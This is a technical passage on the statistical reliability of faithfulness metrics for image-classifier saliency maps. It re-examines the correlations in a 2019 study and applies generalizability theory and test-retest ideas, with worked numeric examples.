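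The claim that fragility contributed to the 2019 correlations is an inference, because Jain and colleagues used larger photos, larger patches and a different network, and did not correlate scores across images. Still, fragility would not need to vary much to matter. Suppose each AOPC score is the image's score under random removal plus a gain specific to the method, and the gains are unrelated to each other and to the random score. Two methods' scores would then correlate at 0.67 if the standard deviation of the random scores were only about 1.4 times that of the gains, even though the methods did not agree at all about which images they explained well.

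### Subtracting the score for random removal

To separate fragility from the quality of the maps, an experimenter can remove pixels from each image in $K$ random orders, average the resulting AOPC scores and subtract that average from each method's score:

$$g_a(x) = s_a(x) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} s_{r_j}(x)$$

Here $s_a(x)$ is method $a$'s score on image $x$, $s_{r_j}(x)$ is the score for random order $j$, and $g_a(x)$ is the gain over random removal. If every order of removal ruins the prediction equally fast, the gain is zero. Suppose the five images in the earlier example had these scores for random removal:

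| | Random removal | Gain of A | Gain of B | Gain of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Image 2 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Image 3 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Image 4 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Image 5 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The correlations are now 0.6 for A and B, −0.3 for A and C, and 0.1 for B and C. Their average is 0.13, down from 0.93, so most of the original agreement came from fragility. Alpha is still −0.12 because the subtraction changes every method's score on an image by the same amount.

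Tomsett and colleagues could have run this check with their 100 random orders per image. They subtracted the random average when they plotted each method's overall score, but they do not state whether they also did so before correlating the scores. If they did not, part of the 0.47 to 0.67 correlation may reflect fragility. Correlations that stayed high after the subtraction would be much better evidence that the same images are hard for different methods.

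The random average must be precise, because any error in it affects all the methods' gains on that image equally and can create a correlation where none exists. Averaging 100 orders cuts the variance of this error to a hundredth of that from a single order. Eiras-Franco and colleagues propose instead subtracting the score for the method's own ranking in reverse, which takes less computation because it needs only one extra score per map. Each method has its own reversed ranking, so the methods do not all share one noisy baseline.

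Random removal is also an imperfect comparison, because it scatters the replaced pixels over the image. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) found that random masking made a network's output fall quite fast at first compared with masking guided by explanations, and it attributes part of the damage to isolated pixels. For some images, replacing scattered pixels might lower the output much more than replacing a compact block. For a method with compact maps, such as Grad-CAM, a closer comparison might be to remove pixels according to its maps for other images.

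#### Differences that remain

Even with a perfect baseline, the gain depends on how the evidence is spread over the image. Samek and colleagues found a smaller gap between saliency methods and random removal on datasets of cluttered scenes than on ImageNet. They explain that cluttered scenes contain evidence almost everywhere. On such images, a correct map can score only slightly better than a random one.

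*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) describes two small models that can be used to calculate the effect. Each adds up four features and outputs 1.0. The features contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in one model, and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the other. Edin and colleagues remove all four features and divide by four, which gives the score for a perfect explanation in each model. The random average and the gain can be calculated from the same numbers.

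| | Perfect explanation | Worst explanation | Random average | Gain of the perfect explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence spread out | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| Evidence concentrated | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.625 | 0.275 |

Both explanations are perfect, but one has more than twice the gain of the other. The same could happen with two images in one network. Good saliency methods would all have higher gains on the image with concentrated evidence, so the methods' scores would correlate even if every map were equally faithful.

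The network's confidence is another common influence. AOPC cannot exceed the original output, so a prediction with a probability of 0.6 has a lower ceiling than one with a probability of 0.99. In the 2019 study, 1,600 of the 10,000 images had a probability of 0.8 or less. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) addresses a similar problem in text models by rescaling scores against the "null difference", a baseline for how far the model's output can change.

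Edin and colleagues go further and rescale each AOPC score so that the worst possible order of removal gets 0 and the best gets 1. Both perfect explanations in the table would then score 1. Their experiments used language models, and they did not test whether the rescaling changes how strongly methods correlate across inputs. Applying it to images would take a lot of computation, because their approximate search for the best and worst orders needs about $BN^2$ model runs for $N$ features, where $B$ is the number of partial orders it keeps at each step. With $B = 5$, which was enough for most of their datasets, and all 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 5 million runs per image, compared with 10,000 for scoring 100 random orders for 100 steps.

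## Whether different metrics agree about the same maps

Tomsett and colleagues tested whether different metrics, such as AOPC-MoRF and F, pick out the same saliency maps as good or bad, which they called "internal consistency reliability". Most of the correlations were low, and they concluded that the metrics measure different things. Noise could also have lowered some of the correlations, and others are hard to interpret because their signs are ambiguous.

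### Correlating two metrics over images

The calculation fixes one saliency method $a$, scores its map of every image $x$ with two metrics $M$ and $N$, and takes Spearman's rho over the images:

$$\rho_{MN}^{(a)} = \rho_{\text{images}}\left(s_a^M(x),\, s_a^N(x)\right)$$

Each saliency method gives one correlation per pair of metrics. A high value means that the metrics agree about which images the method explains well, but they may still disagree about which method is better. In this example, two metrics score maps from methods A and B:

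| | M: A | M: B | N: A | N: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Image 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Image 3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Rho is 1 for A and 1 for B, yet M prefers A on every image and N prefers B.

### The 2019 correlations

Tomsett and colleagues compared four pairs of metrics. They used AOPC after 100 steps and replaced pixels with the mean colour, except in the last row, which compares the two replacement colours.

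| Pair of metrics | Sensitivity | Gradient times input | SHAP | Deep Taylor | Edge detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F and AOPC-MoRF | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| F and AOPC-LeRF | −0.11 | −0.14 | −0.09 | −0.22 | −0.09 |
| AOPC-MoRF and AOPC-LeRF | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| AOPC-MoRF, random and mean colours | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

With 10,000 images, the standard error of each correlation is about 0.01, so most of the differences between saliency methods are real for this network.

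The two AOPC-MoRF versions with different replacement colours agree most closely, as expected, because they replace the same pixels in the same order. Their correlation is 0.57 to 0.77. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the two versions rank a random pair of images in opposite orders 21% to 30% of the time.

### What the signs mean

Lower scores are better on AOPC-LeRF, while higher scores are better on F and AOPC-MoRF. If either of those metrics agrees with AOPC-LeRF, its correlation with the raw AOPC-LeRF scores should therefore be negative. Tomsett and colleagues do not state whether they reversed the AOPC-LeRF scores before computing the correlations, and the meaning of two rows depends on whether they did.

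| Pair of metrics | If the scores are raw | If the scores are reversed |
|---|---|---|
| F and AOPC-LeRF | Weak agreement | Weak disagreement |
| AOPC-MoRF and AOPC-LeRF | Disagreement, strong for SHAP | Agreement, strong for SHAP |

The paper describes F as "slightly anti-correlated" with AOPC-LeRF and treats this as a sign of inconsistency, which would be right only if the scores were reversed. But its formula and plots use raw scores, and raw scores also make the third row easier to explain, because fragile predictions raise both AOPC scores. The effect should be strongest for methods whose lowest-ranked pixels still matter to the network. Gradient times input and SHAP, which did worse than random removal on AOPC-LeRF, have the highest correlations in that row, while edge detection and deep Taylor decomposition, which did best, have the lowest.

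If the scores are raw, F agrees better with the two AOPC scores together than with either alone. Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation between ranks, so the table is enough to work out how the ranks on F correlate with the difference between the ranks on AOPC-MoRF and AOPC-LeRF:

$$\rho(F,\, M-L) = \frac{\rho_{FM}-\rho_{FL}}{\sqrt{2-2\rho_{ML}}}$$

For deep Taylor decomposition, the difference between the two AOPC scores has a correlation with F of (0.24 + 0.22)/√(2 − 0.32), or 0.35. The correlation is 0.38 for sensitivity, 0.26 for gradient times input, 0.19 for edge detection and 0.13 for SHAP. These correlations are low, but each is larger than either of the method's separate correlations with F. Subtracting one score from the other probably cancels something that raises both but has little to do with F, such as fragility.

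### Why the rankings of methods reversed

The metrics also rank the methods differently by average score over the whole test set. On AOPC-MoRF, gradient times input came first when the mean colour replaced pixels, and SHAP came first when random colours did. On AOPC-LeRF, edge detection and deep Taylor decomposition did best with both kinds of replacement, SHAP came third and gradient times input came last. Sarpong and Commey cite the study for the claim that a method ranked highest by one metric is "often" ranked lowest by another. The clear case in the study is gradient times input with the mean colour.

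Tomsett and colleagues suggest two causes. One is how the methods treat plain areas and edges. Edge detection and deep Taylor decomposition give low relevance to large blocks of plain colour. Setting those blocks to the mean colour removes little useful information, which helps both methods on AOPC-LeRF. On AOPC-MoRF, both methods did better with random colours than with the mean, because the mean leaves edges visible.

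That result supports the explanation for AOPC-MoRF but not for AOPC-LeRF. Random colours add speckle to plain areas, so if the two methods led only because the mean colour is a mild replacement, random colours should have reduced their lead, but the ranking stayed the same. Perhaps the network makes little use of plain areas. An edge detector would then be right about its lowest-ranked pixels, even though it ignores the model, and 100 steps of AOPC-LeRF would never reach the pixels the detector gets wrong.

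The other suggested cause is negative relevance. AOPC-LeRF first removes the pixels with the most negative scores, not those with scores closest to zero. Gradient times input and SHAP produce negative scores, and removing a pixel with a negative score should raise the output. But more than half of the test images had outputs above 0.99, which left little room for a rise. An output of 0.995 can rise by only 0.005, but it can fall by almost 1 if the replacement disturbs the network. When Tomsett and colleagues looked only at the 1,600 images with outputs of 0.8 or less, both methods did better than random on AOPC-LeRF.

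This is good evidence that confident predictions contribute to the poor scores, but it does not show that the reversal disappears on less confident ones. Tomsett and colleagues do not report whether either method overtook edge detection on those 1,600 images. Negative relevance also cannot explain the result for sensitivity, which never gives negative scores. Tomsett and colleagues' ordering puts sensitivity fourth on AOPC-LeRF, behind SHAP, so it must also have done worse than random.

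#### Conflicts that do not need a faulty metric

AOPC-MoRF and AOPC-LeRF can also conflict when both work as intended. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) distinguishes metrics that test whether features marked as important matter from those that test whether features marked as unimportant don't matter, and a map can pass one test but fail the other.

*A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) argues that such conflicts are inherent when features share information. Suppose a map for the earlier model, which can recognise a cat from either ear, ranks one ear at the top and the other in the middle. Removing the top-ranked pixels leaves the second ear, so the model still predicts a cat and the map gets a poor AOPC-MoRF score. Removing the lowest-ranked pixels removes only background, so the map gets a good AOPC-LeRF score.

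Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trace part of the conflict to the shape of the removed area. They analyse tests such as ROAR, which retrain the network on altered images. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask that marks the removed pixels, and $x'$ the altered image. The information about the class that remains in the image, $I(x';C)$, splits into two parts:

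$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + \left[I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x')\right]$$

The first term is the information in the remaining pixel values, which the test should measure. The bracket is the information that leaks through the mask. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right, and a perfect map leads the experimenter to blank out the object completely. The remaining pixel values reveal nothing, but the position of the blank area shows which side the object was on. The retrained network can still classify every image correctly, so the perfect map looks useless.

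Rong and colleagues hide the mask by filling each gap with values estimated from the surrounding pixels, plus some noise. They report that MoRF and LeRF then rank the saliency methods more consistently, and that retraining is no longer necessary. So some disagreement between metrics comes from a fault that experimenters can fix. This fault probably explains little of the 2019 reversal, because Tomsett and colleagues did not retrain their network on masked images, so it could not have learned what the masks' shapes meant. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* applied the fix to eight saliency methods and found that their rankings still did not correlate consistently across networks and datasets.

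### From low correlation to different concepts

Tomsett and colleagues argue that two metrics that measured the same thing would give high scores to the same maps. Because the correlations between metrics' scores are low, they infer that the metrics measure different things. They state this without qualification in their introduction, but in their discussion they say only that the metrics were "not necessarily" measuring the same concept.

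The caution is justified because noise also lowers correlations. By the formula given earlier, the correlation between two metrics with independent errors is the correlation between their true scores times $\sqrt{r_1 r_2}$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are their reliabilities over images. If both reliabilities were 0.4, two metrics with identical targets would correlate at only 0.4. The highest correlation between F and AOPC-MoRF, 0.34, would then correspond to 0.85 between the true scores. (The formula is exact for Pearson correlations and approximate for Spearman's rho.)

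Tomsett and colleagues did not estimate these reliabilities. Krippendorff's alpha cannot replace them because it measures whether the order of the saliency methods is the same on every image, while the formula requires a measure of how consistent one method's scores would be if the experimenter scored the same maps again. Even a metric with no random error would have an alpha near 0 if a different method were best on each image.

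Even without reliability estimates, the study's design shows which scores could be noisy. When the mean colour replaces removed pixels, AOPC involves no random choices, so repeating the calculation would give the same scores, and its reliability in this narrow sense is 1. F depends on which 100 pixels are drawn at random. Only F is therefore noisy in the comparisons with AOPC-MoRF, and dividing each correlation by the square root of F's reliability removes the effect of that noise.

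| Assumed reliability of F | Sensitivity, corrected from 0.34 | Deep Taylor, corrected from 0.24 | Gradient times input, corrected from 0.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| 0.12 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.32 |

Noise could explain the whole shortfall for sensitivity only if nearly nine-tenths of the variance in F came from the choice of pixels. That seems extreme, but a reliability well below 0.8 is quite possible. With a standard error of about 0.1 for each F score, reliability would be about 0.56 if one method's scores had a standard deviation of 0.15 across images, and about 0.31 if it were 0.12.

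Random error of this kind cannot explain some of the results. It weakens correlations, but it would reduce a substantial one to 0.00, the value for SHAP, only if the F scores for SHAP were almost pure noise. It also cannot create the correlation of 0.77 between AOPC-MoRF and AOPC-LeRF. If the AOPC-LeRF scores are raw, that correlation means the two metrics systematically give better scores to different SHAP maps, which is stronger evidence of a real difference than any of the low correlations with F. However, fragile predictions alone could produce this difference, so the metrics do not necessarily measure different concepts of faithfulness.

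The formula also assumes that the metrics' errors are independent. AOPC and F may share some errors, which would raise their correlation.

### Later studies of image classifiers

Gevaert and colleagues repeated the calculation with more metrics and averaged the correlations over their 14 saliency methods. Most of the averages were low, with similar patterns on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and they too conclude that the metrics may capture different aspects of a map. Averaging hides how much the correlations depend on the saliency method. That dependence was large in the 2019 study, where the correlation between one pair of metrics ranged from 0.11 to 0.77 across methods.

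Versions of one metric with different replacement values agreed much better. On ImageNet, the correlations between versions that used the dataset mean, a blur or random values were:

| Metric | Mean and blur | Mean and random | Blur and random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, most relevant first | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Deletion, least relevant first | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Insertion, most relevant first | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
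| Insertion, least relevant first | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.62 |

Gevaert and colleagues call the versions with different replacement values largely redundant and recommend choosing one value in advance. That is reasonable for deletion but less so for insertion with random values. The choice may matter more for insertion because it starts from an image made entirely of replacement values.

They also found strongly negative correlations between the MoRF and LeRF versions of the same metric, and concluded that the two contain largely redundant information, so a benchmark can save computation by using only one. As in 2019, what the correlation means depends on the direction of the scores. Their deletion metrics record the average output that remains after removal, so a good map has a low MoRF score and a high LeRF score. A negative correlation between raw scores would therefore mean that the metrics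 agree. But if they first reversed some scores so that higher was always better, a negative correlation would mean that maps that score well on one metric score badly on the other, and using only one would hide this disagreement.

It is not stated whether the correlation used raw or reversed scores. Reversed scores seem more likely, because an image that starts with a high output should tend to keep a higher output under both orders of removal, which would raise the correlation between raw scores. The two studies' results agree in direction if exactly one study put its MoRF and LeRF scores in a common direction, and contradict each other if both or neither did.

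#### Agreement about methods instead of images

Stassin, Englebert and colleagues tested whether metrics agree about which saliency methods are best in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023). They applied 14 metrics to nine saliency methods and three dummy methods (random maps, edge detection and a fixed blob in the centre of the image). For each metric, they averaged each method's scores over 2,000 images, then used Kendall's tau to compare the metrics' rankings of the 12 methods. Tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With 66 pairs, a tau of 0.82 means that two rankings disagree on six of them.

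No two faithfulness metrics had a statistically significant correlation on all three combinations of network and dataset. On ImageNet, the metrics that agreed most were one much like F and a version that perturbs groups of pixels, with a tau of 0.82 on ResNet-50 and 0.73 on VGG-16. On CIFAR-10, deletion by pixels and deletion by patches had a tau of 0.79. Metrics for other properties agreed more closely. Two measures of how complex a map is had a tau of at least 0.94 on all three combinations, so the low agreement among faithfulness metrics is not just a result of comparing few methods.

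A non-significant correlation is only weak evidence that two metrics disagree. If two metrics are unrelated, Kendall's tau across 12 methods has a standard deviation of about 0.22, so even a moderate correlation can be non-significant, especially after Stassin and colleagues' correction for testing many pairs.

The replacement colour had a large effect on these rankings. Stassin and colleagues compared methods and found that, for deletion by pixels, the tau between two colours was sometimes below 0.2. Gevaert and colleagues compared images and found correlations of at least 0.69 between versions of deletion. These results are compatible because two colours can produce similar rankings of images by their maps' scores but different rankings of methods, as metrics M and N did in the example above.

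The dummies show that some of the disagreement comes from bad measurement. None of them uses the model, so a sound faithfulness metric should rank all three near the bottom. No faithfulness metric did so on every network and dataset. Both deletion metrics gave random maps a good rank on ResNet-50, and another metric ranked the fixed blob best on one dataset and worst on the other.

### Strong agreement in document models

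*DocXEval* found much more agreement. It compared 13 saliency methods on four transformer models that classify documents, label the words in them or answer questions about them. It correlated the metrics' rankings of methods, as Stassin and colleagues did, but pooled the results from eight datasets.

Five faithfulness metrics correlated strongly with each other:

- AOPC, measured as the gain over random removal.
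- The area between the MoRF and LeRF curves.
- A version of F that removes features in small batches.
- The correlation between relevance and output change for random groups of features.
- Sufficiency, which measures how well the prediction survives when the model sees only the top-ranked features.

Sensitivity-n correlated with the others at about 0.5 to 0.65. Infidelity and monotonicity did not correlate with any of them. Infidelity is the average squared gap between the output changes a map predicts and the actual changes. Monotonicity measures whether the output rises at every step as the experimenter adds features in order of relevance.

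These last two results arose because the scores varied too little to correlate with other metrics, regardless of what the two metrics measure. Monotonicity gives only a yes or a no, and a single small dip in the curve makes it a no, so nearly every map failed. Infidelity gave almost the same score to every method except two based on attention. Stassin and colleagues had the same problem with monotonicity and replaced the yes or no with the percentage of steps that rose.

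Several features of the study may explain why the other metrics agreed well. Averaging over up to 1,000 documents removes most of the noise in individual scores. An F with a reliability of 0.4 on single images could be very reliable as an average, so F and AOPC may agree about methods even when they barely agree about single images. The researchers also grouped the inputs into whole words and image patches, and chose the replacement values that reduced the models' accuracy least.

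Shared settings may also have inflated the agreement. Most of the metrics used the same groups and replacement values, and so did the saliency methods that work by perturbing the input, which may have given those methods an advantage on several metrics at once. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) likewise found that metrics with similar mechanisms tend to rank methods similarly, while a metric designed to correct the weaknesses of earlier ones gave different rankings.

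### Disagreement without measurement error

Shanklin and colleagues argue that metrics can disagree even if they have no errors and are based on the same general idea of faithfulness. Disagreement can arise because people hold rival concepts of faithfulness, make one concept precise in different ways, or use imperfect methods to measure one precisely defined quantity. Of these, only the third is measurement error, and they think the second best explains the differences between existing metrics.

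A small example proves that metrics can disagree about the same maps. The model in it has four features and outputs 20 when all are present. Removing one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations give the features different relevance scores, and the explanations are evaluated with three metrics. Two of the metrics are comprehensiveness, which is the drop in output when the two features with the highest relevance scores are removed, and sufficiency, which is the drop when only those two are kept.

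| Relevance scores | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each metric ranks a different explanation higher. The first explanation matches the effect of removing each feature alone, so its infidelity is 0. But its top two features alone give an output of only 1, because the first feature's effect depends on the others being present, while the second explanation's top two give 7. Nothing in the calculation is random, so repeating or averaging the measurements would not make the metrics agree.

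Shanklin and colleagues explain the conflict by noting that a list of relevance scores has no fixed interpretation. A reader may take it as a prediction of how much the output will change, as an order of importance, or as a way to select the features that matter, and each interpretation calls for a different test. The metrics in the 2019 study fit this account well. F compares the sizes of the relevance scores and the output changes, AOPC-MoRF tests whether the prediction depends on the top-ranked pixels, and AOPC-LeRF tests whether it holds without the lowest-ranked ones.

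The example shows that sound metrics can conflict, but it does not show how often they do in trained networks. In *DocXEval*, metrics of all three types ranked the saliency methods similarly, so the choice between them may matter less in practice than the example suggests. A different interpretation of faithfulness also does not convincingly justify a metric that scores random maps higher than maps from real saliency methods, as some did in the experiments by Stassin and colleagues.

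Shanklin and colleagues allow that the value that replaces a removed feature may be part of the definition of faithfulness in one setting and a source of error in another. In the 2019 study, AOPC-MoRF scores computed with mean and random replacement colours correlated at 0.57 to 0.77. If the colour is part of the definition, the correlations compare two related but different quantities. They estimate the metric's reliability if the colour is an arbitrary detail, and are then too low by the standards for tests used to make decisions about individuals.

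## Separating measurement error from real differences between images

A metric's ranking of saliency methods can vary between images for two reasons. The metric may be too noisy to rank the methods consistently, or the best method may really differ from one image to the next. Only the first is a fault in the metric, since a good metric ought to detect real differences. Krippendorff's alpha can be equally low in both cases.

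### The objection to treating images as raters

A saliency method may do well on one image and badly on another, so a difference between its scores on two images, each with its own maps, need not be measurement error. The images are more like two gymnastics routines, which can deserve different marks. If two judges give the same routine marks of 9 and 5, however, at least one of them has made a mistake, or they are applying different standards.

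Real differences between images could lower alpha even if a metric is valid. Tomsett and colleagues standardised the network's inputs, so a pixel with the dataset's mean colour had a value of zero, and gradient times input gives almost no relevance to pixels close to the mean. If the network recognised a grey truck by its dull bodywork, gradient times input could miss that evidence, while sensitivity, which uses only the gradient, might find it. On a bright red truck, gradient times input might be the better method. A valid metric would then rank the two methods differently on the two images, which would lower alpha.

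*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* argues, by contrast, that a metric for choosing between saliency methods should ideally rank them the same way on every image, because this makes it easier to identify the best method for future tasks. But if no method is best on every image, only an inaccurate metric could produce the same ranking each time.

Comparing rankings instead of raw scores does not solve the problem, because it cancels out only the difficulty that affects every method equally.

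A second scoring of the same maps can separate noise from repeatable differences. In the example below, the imaginary metrics S and N both use random colours. In the first scoring, the two metrics happen to agree on method A's lead over method B for every image. A negative lead means B scored higher. The researcher then scores the same maps again with new colours.

| | Lead of A, first scoring (S and N) | Lead of A, second scoring (S) | Lead of A, second scoring (N) |
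|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.30 | 0.28 | −0.15 |
| Image 2 | −0.10 | −0.12 | 0.20 |
| Image 3 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Image 4 | −0.20 | −0.17 | 0.05 |

In the first scoring, each method wins on two images, so alpha is low and identical for both metrics. In the second scoring, the leads are nearly the same under S, but the winner changes on three of the four images under N. The differences between images are therefore mostly repeatable for S and mostly noise for N.

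### Splitting the scores into four variances

Generalizability theory extends this idea to any number of methods and images. It estimates the contribution of each cause of inconsistency separately, whereas classical test theory combines them all in a single error term. Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out the theory in a 1972 book, and *Generalizability Theory* (Shavelson and Webb, 1981) reviews its first years of use.

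The theory usually deals with people who answer test questions. Some people are better than others, some questions are harder than others, and some people do unusually well on particular questions. Verhelst (2004), in *Generalizability Theory*, a guide for language examiners, gives the example of John, who is especially good on the first two questions. With saliency methods in place of people and images in place of questions, the score of method $a$ on image $i$ in scoring run $r$ is

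$$X_{air} = \mu + M_a + I_i + (MI)_{ai} + E_{air}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average. The other terms are deviations that average to zero. The theory assumes they are independent, so their variances add up to the total variance. The example below uses made-up variances.

| Source | What it describes | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Method, $M$ | Some methods score higher on average over all images | 1 |
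| Image, $I$ | Some images give every method a higher score | 6 |
| Method by image, $MI$ | A method does unusually well or badly on a particular image | 2 |
| Error, $E$ | The score changes when the researcher scores the same map again | 1 |

A reliability coefficient is the share of the relevant variance that two sets of scores have in common. A researcher can calculate three different coefficients from these four variances, depending on what they want to know.

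| Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do two images agree about the methods? | 1 / (1 + 2 + 1) | 0.25 |
| Do two methods' scores rise and fall over the same images? | 6 / (6 + 2 + 1) | 0.67 |
| Do the differences between methods on one image repeat in a second scoring? | (1 + 2) / (1 + 2 + 1) | 0.75 |

For the first question, the image variance drops out because an image that raises every method's score equally does not change the differences between methods. Scores from two images share only the method variance, since each image has its own method-by-image effects. The second question reverses the roles, so the method variance drops out and the scores share the image variance. For the third, the image stays the same, so the method effects and method-by-image effects both repeat, and only the error changes.

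The same dataset therefore looks unreliable to someone who wants to predict the ranking on a new image, and fairly reliable to someone who wants to compare the maps of one image. Shavelson and Webb credit the option of swapping what is measured with what counts as error to Jean Cardinet and colleagues, who called it the principle of symmetry. Psychologists nearly always want to compare people, but an educational researcher may want to compare test questions, and differences between people then become a source of error.

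The first two results correspond to inter-rater and inter-method reliability, but they use raw scores, while the 2019 statistics use ranks. If the scores are normally distributed and there are five methods, a raw-score correlation of 0.25 between images would correspond to an average rank correlation of about 0.20. Over many images, a raw-score correlation of 0.67 between methods would correspond to a rank correlation of 0.65.

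Verhelst also describes a case where each person takes a different test. The equivalent here is scoring method A on one set of images and method B on another, as happens when a developer compares average scores from two papers. Differences between the images then no longer cancel out, so the coefficient for a single image per method falls from 0.25 to 0.10.

### What the 2019 figures imply

The two published statistics are enough for a rough estimate of the variances in the 2019 study. For AOPC-MoRF after 100 steps with the mean colour and no edge detection, alpha was 0.37 and the average correlation between methods was 0.67. If the method-by-image and error variances are scaled to sum to 1, the method variance is 0.37/0.63, or 0.59, and the image variance is 0.67/0.33, or 2.03. Differences between images therefore make up about 56% of the total variance, differences between methods 16%,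 and the method-by-image and error variances together 28%.

AOPC with the mean colour involves no random choices, so the whole 28% is method-by-image variance and the alpha of 0.37 cannot be due to noise.

The published figures also help show whether random colours reduced alpha from 0.37 to 0.13 by adding noise or by changing what the metric responds to. Noise that is independent for each map would lower both alpha and the correlation between methods, but it would not change the ratio of method variance to image variance. With the mean colour, that ratio was 0.59/2.03, or 0.29. With random colours, the method variance is 0.13/0.87, or 0.15, on the same scale. The correlation between methods was at least 0.47, the lowest value that Tomsett and colleagues report for AOPC-MoRF, so the image variance was at least 0.47/0.53, or 0.89. The ratio therefore fell to at most 0.17. Noise alone does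 not explain this drop, so random colours probably also brought the methods' average scores closer together relative to the differences between images. The calculation is approximate because it applies formulas for raw scores to rank correlations and assumes that the random colours did not shift all of an image's scores together.

#### Repeatable differences can still be wrong

A repeatable difference between images need not be a difference in faithfulness. Suppose one method gives high relevance to an object that the network does rely on, and the object's colour is close to the dataset mean. Replacing its pixels with the mean barely changes the image, so the method gets a low AOPC-MoRF score every time. In generalizability theory, this scoring error would be part of the method-by-image variance, just as a real weakness of the method would be.

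To find such mistakes, a researcher can also vary the replacement colour and treat it as another source of variance. If A beats B on an image with every reasonable colour, the difference is more likely to come from the maps. If the winner depends on the colour, the difference comes from an interaction between the maps and the replacement. Tomsett and colleagues scored every map with both kinds of replacement, so their data could support this analysis. Their published correlations between the two versions do not show whether the winner depends on the colour, because they compare one method's scores across many images and so include the large differences between images.

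The researcher must choose whether to count the effect of colour as error. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, stress that no definition of a repeated measurement is right for every purpose. The researcher must decide which conditions could change without changing the quantity of interest, and then collect data in which those conditions vary.

### Scoring the same maps again

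One score per map is not enough to separate the method-by-image variance from the error variance. In the example, a single scoring would show only that the two add up to 3, so the split could be 2 and 1, or 0 and 3.

A second scoring solves this. The researcher scores every map twice with independent random choices and takes the difference between the two scores. The overall average and the method, image and method-by-image effects are the same both times, so they cancel, and half of the average squared difference is the error variance:

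$$\hat\sigma_E^2 = \frac{1}{2km}\sum_{a,i}(X_{ai1}-X_{ai2})^2$$

Here $k$ is the number of methods and $m$ the number of images. In the example, the average squared difference would be 2, which gives an error variance of 1 and leaves a method-by-image variance of 2.

The second scoring must repeat every step that involves chance. Verhelst illustrates this with young musicians who play for a jury. If a musician happens to play one piece badly, every juror gives a low mark, but their agreement does not show how well the musician would play the piece on another day. Saliency methods such as LIME and RISE have the same problem because they use random samples to produce their maps. If a researcher scores one LIME map ten times, the scores may agree closely, even though a new LIME map of the same image would score differently. Separating this error from real differences between images requires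 a new map for each scoring.

#### Test-retest reliability

Test-retest reliability is the correlation between two scorings of the same images with the same metric. Tomsett and colleagues did not measure it because their saliency methods and network were deterministic, although AOPC with random colours and both versions of F involve chance.

A retest of F must draw new pixel positions. If the colour is fixed, repeating the calculation with the same 100 positions would make F look perfectly reliable. Similarly, in an example from Verhelst, a student always takes tests in a noisy school. The noise lowers the score by the same amount each time, so retesting at that school will not reveal it.

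Taking more samples within a score does not replace a retest. For example, *VARSHAP* (2025) used a version of F with 100 runs, each removing a random group of six features. The metric combines the 100 runs into a single correlation, so they make the score more precise, but only a second set of 100 runs would show how much the score varies.

A test-retest correlation also depends on which scores go into it. In the example with variances of 1 for method, 6 for image, 2 for their interaction and 1 for error, the differences between methods on one image have a test-retest reliability of 0.75. For a single method across many images, the large image variance counts as true variance, and the reliability rises to (6 + 2)/(6 + 2 + 1), or 0.89. Across all methods and images together, it is 0.90. A developer choosing the better of two maps for an image needs the 0.75, but could easily find the 0.90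 in a paper.

Retesting is simpler for metrics than for people. Lee and Harris explain that direct retests are uncommon in education because they double the testing time, and that memory, fatigue or practice can affect the second result. None of these three affects a network with fixed weights, and a second scoring takes only computing time.

The network itself can also vary. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022), a paper on measuring social bias in language models, proposes two kinds of retest for this. One trains the same model from different random starting points, and the other compares versions from neighbouring stages of training, such as 99% and 100%. The paper cites earlier studies that found low consistency across starting points. For saliency metrics, retesting across starting points matters to a researcher who wants to recommend a method for all networks of a certain design, but much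 less to a developer who only needs to explain one finished network.

### Averages over many images

Most papers rank saliency methods by their average scores, and averages can be reliable even when single images disagree. Averaging over $n$ images keeps the method variance and divides the method-by-image and error variances by $n$:

$$r_n = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + (\sigma_{MI}^2+\sigma_E^2)/n}$$

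This is another form of the Spearman-Brown formula. In the example, an average over 27 images has a reliability of 1/(1 + 3/27), or 0.9. Scoring one image 27 times would work much less well because repetition reduces only the measurement error. Agreement with another image scored 27 times would be 1/(1 + 2 + 1/27), or 0.33, and more repetitions could not raise it above one third.

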